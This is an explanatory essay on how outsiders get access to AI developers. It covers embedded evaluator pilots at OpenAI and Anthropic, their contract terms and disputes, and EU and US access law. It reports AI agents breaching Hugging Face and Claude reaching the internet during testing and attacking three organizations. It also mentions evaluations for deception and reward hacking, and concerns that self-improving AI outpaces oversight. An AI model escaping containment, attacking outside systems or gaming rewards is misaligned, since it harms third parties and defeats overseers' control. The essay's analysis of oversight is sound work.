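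Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. It plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the two organizations have not settled the details.

Staff from Goodfire, which specializes in analyzing models' internals, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is not independent scrutiny in the way the other three projects are.

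### The contracts term by term

Apollo's and Transluce's terms can be set beside what the Forum asked for.

| Term | The Forum's minimum | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | None set | Four months, with six people | Six weeks from early December |
| Models and records | Whatever senior staff use for comparable assessments | In the first stage, selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, plus selected tests and many transcripts |
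| Conversations with staff | Candid and one on one | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with others who approach it | None listed in the published terms |
| Redaction | Only to protect critical interests | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
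| Right to disclose limits | Full transparency about terms and access | Yes, including how redactions affected the conclusions | Yes, including which requests for access OpenAI declined |

The agreements come closest to the Forum's minimum on disclosing limits. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. The right to report this places little burden on a company that behaves well, and it makes a bad refusal embarrassing. OpenAI's ordinary testing contracts, by contrast, keep their own terms confidential.

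The agreements fall well short of making access decisions independent of the company. Transluce can request more access during the work, but OpenAI chooses whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves each member of the embedded team, and can screen for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those checks are sensible. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys earlier in the year and had later probed its public systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. An organization that held OpenAI's training records would be a tempting target, and making evaluators work on OpenAI's premises and devices reduces the risk.

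Money looks like a smaller problem. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. The academics in the 2020 study had much the same arrangement. METR receives access and tokens from AI companies, but it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably survive a dispute with any one company. A smaller organization might not, which is why the Forum wanted funding that would continue after such a dispute.

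The redaction clauses are broad. The Forum would let a company protect intellectual property, but Transluce's agreement adds "other non-public information", and METR's arrangement with Anthropic covered any non-public information. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator is there to see is non-public, so such clauses cover almost all of the evidence. Apollo has a somewhat better term, which bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction just because a finding looks bad. But OpenAI could often cite confidentiality instead, since evidence that embarrasses it will usually be confidential too.

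Transluce is also barred from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo's main argument for embedding evaluators was that the Hugging Face problem arose long before any release. If Transluce found a similar problem in an internal-only model, it could tell the company's overseers but not the public. The rule has a plausible commercial purpose, since rivals would like to know what an unreleased model can do. But OpenAI could keep the model's capabilities secret and still let Transluce publish a one-sentence warning.

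If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the issue with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the unredacted report. This is much better than the appeals process for ordinary users, which starts with OpenAI's support team. Still, the committee belongs to OpenAI's own foundation, and Transluce's terms list no higher authority.

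The strangest rule is that Apollo cannot publish information from a discussion with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. There is a decent argument for this rule, because an engineer speaking casually may be wrong about a system that another team built. But the most valuable information an employee can give an evaluator is often something the company would not put in writing.

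### What critics objected to

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticized the program in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She called the scope of the access "very narrow" and said that only two of the four organizations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. She likened the arrangement to being an employee who has no Slack and can discuss company information only with colleagues on a list.

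Access to a company's messaging app matters because formal documents record what the company decided, while messages are more likely to show who objected and which problems people noticed and then dropped. The psychologist who asks what a company knew about teenagers is asking for that kind of record. Messages also contain medical news and gossip, so a developer would have good grounds for refusing to share the whole archive. It could still let an evaluator search the channels where staff discuss a particular training run.

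The list of pre-approved employees is a more serious drawback. Von Arx says employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An evaluator who can speak freely only to people on a list may hear mostly about problems the company already expected to discuss. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to others and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Employees may still hesitate to talk, because OpenAI had recently fired Korbak and colleagues, one of whom had been METR's contact in the Hugging Face investigation.

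OpenAI's main reply was that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and to share what it learns. The reply is partly fair, since starting a new kind of program with six weeks and a handful of models is prudent. But standards did exist, at least in draft, and OpenAI had not met all of them. The Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and they refer to AEF-1, a more detailed set of terms that some evaluators had already adopted and that Transluce will use to document the conditions of its pilot.

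Transluce, one of the evaluators, announced its pilot three days before OpenAI did and wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

### The December dispute

Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disputing what they had agreed. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterized the initial access the company had intended to give. He said OpenAI was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence its decision while talks continued.

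The two statements may be closer than they sound. OpenAI had described a two-stage assessment, and Chen's word "initial" suggests that he was talking about the first stage. A company might reasonably begin with one training run and move on to others. But OpenAI had promised selected "models and training checkpoints" for that first stage, together with monitoring systems and flagged behavior, and it is difficult to fit all of that into one part of one model's training.

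Evidence from part of one training run could support the claim that training did not reward subversion in that part, but it would reveal almost nothing about whether models had attempted subversion while employees were using them. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to evaluate. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had earlier said the pilot's terms fell below its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

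Apollo may have signed because it thought partial access was better than none and that it could negotiate for more from inside. It also wanted to become an embedded evaluator and had few companies to choose from. The academics in Social Science One took a similar risk with Facebook in 2018 and received only a fraction of the data they had expected. Apollo at least complained during the talks, when it could still change the outcome.

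### What METR published about Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic has gone further, so it is a first test of whether a developer will let an embedded evaluator publish unwelcome findings.

The speed of Anthropic's research is a safety question because a company whose AI builds better AI, which then does the same, might lose the ability to check each step. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found capabilities improving at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

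*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

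The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in these estimates, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Speaking for herself, she concluded from the public version that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

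METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public therefore learned from an outside organization, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, that the company might have crossed its own threshold months earlier.

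In an earlier case, METR (2026) published a review in May concluding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its argument on the same subject. METR then wrote an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines they had discussed. METR kept its access and went on to carry out the deeper assessment.

Anthropic therefore let METR publish its conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The conclusions were also a fairly mild test of Anthropic's willingness to allow publication. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and investors may like to hear that a company's research is going twice as fast. A finding that managers had ignored a warning, or that a released chatbot was harming its users, would be harder to let through.

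### Compared with 2020

The academics in the 2020 election study could not access Meta's raw data, but they had the final say over their papers. The outside evaluators at OpenAI in 2026 have nearly the opposite strengths. METR can query checkpoints and Transluce can read raw reasoning, but OpenAI can ask Transluce to leave evidence out of its report. Readers of the election study could follow each analysis in print but had to trust Meta's staff to have run it properly, whereas readers of the AI reports will know that someone outside the company examined the evidence but may not be able to see it themselves.

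The pilots are much faster than the election study, which took nearly three years to produce its first papers. By Cotra's account, METR's investigation of Anthropic took a few months. A finding that arrives so quickly can still affect a decision about the next model. But six weeks is not long to understand another organization's tests, let alone find out what they miss.

Nobody in the AI pilots has quite the role that Wagner had as an independent observer. The evaluators report on their own working conditions, which they know better than an observer could, but they also have reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in 2027, and Apollo is still negotiating. Apollo's complaint suggests that evaluators will sometimes complain anyway. An observer who wanted nothing from the company would still be useful, and would cost little compared with the computing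 that OpenAI already pays for.

An AI company may retrain its models and adjust its monitors during an assessment, much as Meta made emergency changes to its feed while academics were studying it. METR is better placed than those academics to notice such changes because it will have checkpoints and records from the run it is studying, but it could still miss a change to the next run. OpenAI's evaluators mostly have different assignments, so one may not catch another's mistake.

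Wagner's description of Meta's 2020 election study, "independence by permission," applies equally to the new pilots. OpenAI chose the evaluators, approves the people Transluce sends, and decides whether Transluce may see more. It can also revoke the access, as Meta could in 2020.

The AI pilots offer less than Facebook did for research on people. In the 2020 election study, academics could test how product changes affected thousands of users. The embedded evaluators are studying models, training and monitoring. Transluce works on child safety elsewhere, but its pilot at OpenAI is about deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Our psychologist would learn more from a chatbot experiment modeled on the election study, with consenting users given a warmer or a more cautious version for three months, than from working in OpenAI's offices.

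## What changes when the law requires access

Anthropic and OpenAI let embedded evaluators in voluntarily and can end the arrangement at any time. The largest social media platforms in the European Union no longer have a choice about researcher access, at least on paper, because Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to provide data. Article 40 is therefore the nearest thing to a natural experiment on what a legal duty changes.

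The effect of the access duty is hard to isolate. The duty began while platforms were closing their free interfaces around the world, so a before-and-after comparison mixes two changes. Researchers outside the EU can also apply, so there is no unaffected group to compare with. But the first results do show where researchers with a legal right to data can be held up in getting it.

### How Article 40 works

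Article 40 covers services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. It has separate rules for public and non-public data.

Public data means what anyone can see on the service, such as posts and like counts. Researchers may ask for it if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can keep the data secure, and study a "systemic risk", such as illegal content, election interference or harm to minors. Both academics and nonprofit staff can qualify. They apply to the platform, which decides whether to approve the application.

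Non-public data can include "personalized recommendation histories or internal documentation", according to a guide by the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute. Our psychologist, who wanted the list of posts that Instagram showed a particular fourteen-year-old, could request it by this route. For these requests, a national regulator vets the researcher, and the platform has no say in who qualifies.

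1. The researcher applies to the regulator in her own country or to the one where the platform has its EU base. For Meta, X, TikTok and Google, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which makes the final decision either way.
2. The regulator checks that she works for a research organization, has no commercial interest, can protect the data, needs all of it, and will publish her results free of charge. Tech Policy Press puts the time limit at 80 working days.
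3. If she passes, the regulator sends the platform a "reasoned request", which specifies the data and the conditions of access. Under Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009*, as amended, the platform "shall provide access".
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on two grounds only. Either it does not have the data, or access would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose an alternative that would still serve the research.
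5. The regulator has another 15 days to decide. A platform that still disagrees can seek mediation or go to court.

Many of the details come from a delegated act, a set of secondary rules that the Commission adopted in July 2025 and that took effect that October. Platforms must also publish catalogues of the data researchers can request.

The time limits add up to nearly five months before the psychologist sees any data, assuming nobody goes to mediation or court. Eighty working days are 16 weeks, and the two 15-day periods make up the rest.

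### The first year of requests for non-public data

On October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened, Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague applied for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Some of the data was public but hard to collect through TikTok's API, and some was internal, such as guidelines for enforcing the platform's rules. They received a rejection on February 19, 2026.

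*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) reports that the application failed on five of seven criteria. Coimisiún na Meán found that the team had not provided enough information about its commercial independence, its data security, its need for the data over the period requested, or what it would publish. The team's members worked full time at two Dutch universities, but they failed to prove that they were researchers because they had sent documents in a language other than English or Irish, the only two the regulator accepts. The regulator now warns applicants about this on its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* page.

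These applicants were unusually well prepared. Two had taken part in a pilot, hosted by the European Research Council, on how to implement Article 40. They wrote their data plans to the standard that had won them research grants, but concluded afterwards that an application is a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They also applied before the regulators published much of their guidance.

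Other applicants have done no better. Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, nearly seven months after the portal opened, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and some concerned AI features. In mid-September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference in Hamburg that regulators had not approved any applications, according to notes on her talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). She also said that applicants need a data management plan, a data protection assessment and security controls that meet an international standard. A psychologist who wanted to compare Instagram with TikTok would have to apply twice.

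By mid-September, no platform had yet had to answer a reasoned request. The delay came from a few regulators with limited staff and from applicants who were new to administrative law. This matters for the comparison with AI because the part of Article 40 that takes selection away from the company had produced no data in almost a year. It may only be a slow start, like that of the American law on reporting drug trials.

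### What platforms did with requests for public data

The public-data rules have been in use for longer, and approval rates differ widely between companies under the same law. In notes from March 2026, Bruns reports that X was rejecting about three quarters of applications while TikTok was approving about three quarters. TikTok had accepted none of the 21 applications in a survey by Mimizuka and colleagues about a year earlier, so either its practice improved or the two counts covered different kinds of applicants.

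Approved researchers still face limits on what they may do with the data. Scott and Seiling found terms that would rule out ordinary research. YouTube barred researchers from deriving insights into its "usage, revenue" or other parts of its business, which could prohibit a study of how long teenagers keep watching. X barred them from monitoring "sensitive events". Researchers who compared the official data with data they had scraped often found gaps.

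NetLab UFRJ's transparency index rated the access Meta gives researchers to user posts equally low in the EU, Brazil and the UK, although only the EU had a law like Article 40 in force. The index favors downloadable data, so it may miss some improvement inside Meta's closed environment.

Researchers can also sue. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, access to public data before Germany's federal election. The court lifted the order in May, after the election, ruling that the case had not been urgent enough for emergency relief.

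On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the DSA. The fine covered failures in researcher access, a paid blue checkmark that misled users about who had been verified, and an inadequate archive of advertisements. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, the Commission found that researchers could no longer collect the data independently and that X's own application process was full of obstacles. X had 90 working days, until around mid-April 2026, to remedy the access failures. It has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court.

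Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reported that the fine was lower than expected and that the Commission had not based it on the revenues of Musk's other companies. The fine came two years after the Commission opened its case in December 2023. A platform that expects a moderate fine after two years of restricting access might reasonably decide to keep restricting it. Under the earlier formula, a legal penalty makes granting access worthwhile only if the penalty is both large and likely.

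The threat of a penalty has worked better on AliExpress, a Chinese shopping site. It offered the Commission binding commitments that give researchers several ways to get data, which is why Scott and Seiling regard the commitments as a useful baseline. But AliExpress had less to fear from researchers than X did, since few researchers write about hate speech in shopping listings.

### Who may inspect an AI model in Europe

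The EU's AI Act handles access differently. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers sell. It can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model.

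An academic could get deep access to a closed model as one of the Commission's experts, but she could not choose the model or the question, and the Act's confidentiality rules would apply to what she learned. The Act gives researchers no right to apply for access on their own behalf. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but researchers have no procedure for requesting more.

The AI rules come closest to Article 40 in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that follow the code can use it to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

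For models that could pose systemic risks, signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test the model before release. They may skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or if a proper search turns up no suitable evaluator. After release, they promise to give "an adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, to its raw reasoning where it has any, and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

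The Code also contains a safe harbor much like the one Longpre and colleagues asked companies to adopt voluntarily. Signatories may not retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators respect users' data, avoid endangering the public and follow a disclosure procedure. The developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. By contrast, the contract excerpts OpenAI has published require testers to get its written approval before publishing and set no deadline for giving it.

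However, the developer still picks the evaluators. It has to publish its selection criteria, but no regulator reviews its choices as one does under Article 40. The protection also covers only evaluators the developer has accepted, so a psychologist who tests a chatbot through her own paid account gets none. Her subject may not fit the Code either, since the Code concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

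### The Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's new powers soon faced a test. In the same summer that OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information, partly to find out whether the agents had attacked anyone in the EU.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only the requests and said officials were assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

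The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Lawyers quoted in October doubted that the Act covered them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Apollo Research argued for embedded evaluators because the worst problems can arise long before a release. If the exemption covers everything that happens before release, Europe's inspectors might have to wait until those problems reach the market.

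The inquiry has so far given the Commission information, but the public has learned very little from it. Though this is normal for an investigation, it is another reason to distinguish a regulator's access from researchers' access.

### ChatGPT under the platform law

Europe's platform law, the DSA, may help our psychologist more than its AI law. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists harm to minors and to users' mental well-being among these risks. Article 40 will also apply to ChatGPT.

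Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation may not reach far enough because it rests on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, and many conversations involve no search. It is unclear, for example, whether the law covers a chat in which a teenager tells ChatGPT that she hates her body. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it might, because OpenAI must assess risks from "related systems" and not only from search. Both work at AWO, an agency that advises organizations on such laws, and they had argued for this kind of designation three years earlier.

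If their reading holds, a vetted psychologist could request non-public data about teenagers' use of ChatGPT, such as the results of a trial in which OpenAI made the chatbot warmer for some users. OpenAI reports under the DSA through an Irish company, so her application would probably end up with Coimisiún na Meán, which already handles requests for data from most large platforms.

The right to public data will help a researcher less with ChatGPT than with X. On X it covers millions of posts, but almost nothing on ChatGPT's interface is public, because each user sees only their own conversations.

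In the week the new rules took effect, the German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch requested data on another AI product, Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results. It wants to know how many people still click through to websites and how many stop at the summary. Only Google has those figures. The request shows how Article 40 can give researchers data on the use of an AI product without exposing the model's weights.

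### Government access and uninvited testers in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of Article 40 for either industry. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework, with no license requirement, under which developers give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. But the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result works like licensing.

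Academics get nothing from the framework. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it, so outsiders cannot easily learn what the government tests or finds. The government's access can also reduce other people's access, as it did when the White House asked developers to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them.

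American researchers who test a model without an invitation depend on exceptions to the law. The main anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids unauthorized access to computers. Under a 2022 Justice Department policy, federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as testing or fixing a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make products safer.

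A psychologist who asks a chatbot about self-harm is not really looking for a security flaw, so that definition may not cover her. She gets more help from another part of the policy, under which prosecutors should not charge someone merely for breaking a website's terms of service, for example by using a false name on a social network that forbids it. Registering as an imaginary fifteen-year-old is a similar violation. But the policy binds only federal prosecutors, who could change it, and a company could still sue her for breach of contract or close her account.

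Copyright law creates a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Copyright Office recommends exemptions every three years, and in 2024 it recommended against one for research into bias and other harmful output in generative AI. The Office took the researchers' concerns seriously but found that their problems came mostly from companies' control over accounts rather than from section 1201, and an exemption would not have stopped a developer from suspending those accounts.

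That reasoning makes a quick legal fix less likely, but it supports Longpre and colleagues' request for protection from suspension. The existing exemption for security research remains. The next exemptions are due in October 2027, but even broad ones would let companies decide whether to suspend accounts.

### Whether duties produce only minimal compliance

One objection to a law like Article 40 is that companies will do the least they can get away with, and the record of public data requests offers plenty of support for this. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", which invites minimal compliance. Platforms have read the word narrowly, as ready-made sets of anonymous totals. A psychologist may need, for example, the sequence of videos one teenager saw or the memo in which staff discussed them. Weller found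 the platforms' data catalogues superficial, and researchers who don't know what a company holds can't ask for it precisely.

AI developers could do the same. A company required to share "model evaluations" might supply a table of scores without the transcripts that explain them, and one required to provide access to a model might offer the version with the strictest filters.

But minimal compliance has to be compared with what companies do when no law applies. X priced most academics out of data they had once collected for free, and outsiders had no formal way to object. Under the DSA, the Commission could find X's procedures unlawful and fine the company. A legal duty also lets employees who favor access point to a legal risk instead of asking for a favor. Minimal compliance is therefore a good reason to write more precise duties rather than to have none.

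Capacity may be a harder problem than the definition of "data", since no definition will help a university that can't afford secure servers. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a commentary by researchers in an 18-month pilot, found misaligned incentives, large differences in resources between platforms and universities, and procedural bottlenecks. Its recommendations include public money for independent research infrastructure.

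### The danger of forcing models open

The other objection, which is more specific to AI, is that a leak of a model's weights could harm people who never used the model, whereas a leak of Instagram's viewing records would harm the people in them. Every university that held a copy of the weights would be another place to steal them from. Outside testing has also let models go beyond their intended limits, even with professional testers in charge.

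This is a strong argument against making developers give every qualified academic weights or models with reduced safeguards. It is much weaker against inspection on the developer's own machines. METR can query checkpoints at OpenAI without taking copies away, and the AI Act lets the Commission's experts examine a model through an API. The argument doesn't apply to a right to query a public product, because hundreds of millions of people can already use it.

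Copying Article 40 for AI developers would create a problem, though, because it lets a platform ask a regulator to change a request that would endanger trade secrets or security. That exception covers some of what researchers want from a social media company, but it could cover nearly everything they want from an AI developer except querying the model. Checkpoints, training records and raw reasoning are commercially valuable, and some could help an attacker. A regulator would have to judge each claim, and few regulators have staff who can tell whether a set of activations would help a rival.

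### What could be copied for AI

The parts of Article 40 that are useful for AI mostly cover who decides on access and what a company must do when it objects. Its descriptions of the data fit AI less well.

| Part of Article 40 | Could a law on AI copy it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator vets the researchers | Yes | The developer would no longer choose who studies it |
| A company that objects must propose an alternative | Yes | A security objection would lead to a safer form of access instead of a refusal |
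| Companies publish a catalogue of their data | Yes | Outsiders don't know which usage records, trials or test results a developer has |
| Researchers can get public data | Only as a right to query models and publish the results | Conversations are private, but anyone can query the product until the developer closes their account |
| Vetted researchers can get non-public data | For usage statistics and experiments, yes; for model internals, only on secure premises; for copies of closed weights, no | The possible harm differs greatly between these |
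| Companies can object on grounds of trade secrets | Only with narrower wording | It could otherwise block almost all deep access |
| The duty applies above 45 million users | No | A model that only the company's staff use may be the most dangerous one it has |

The right to query would be the easiest to enforce and the cheapest for companies, which already run the service. A law could bar developers from suspending a registered researcher for testing a public model, unless they could show a regulator evidence of misuse. The researcher would still pay for her queries, and the developer could keep its safeguards on. This would remove the risk that an automated filter ends the psychologist's study, and she would not need Coimisiún na Meán to read a security plan before she started.

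Usage data would need the slower procedure, since teenagers' conversations deserve at least as much protection as their viewing histories. If lawmakers copied the vetting without paying for more staff, researchers would face the same delays. Goanta and Iamnitchi waited nearly four months to learn that some of their documents were in the wrong language. During a wait that long, an AI developer might replace the model a researcher had applied to study.
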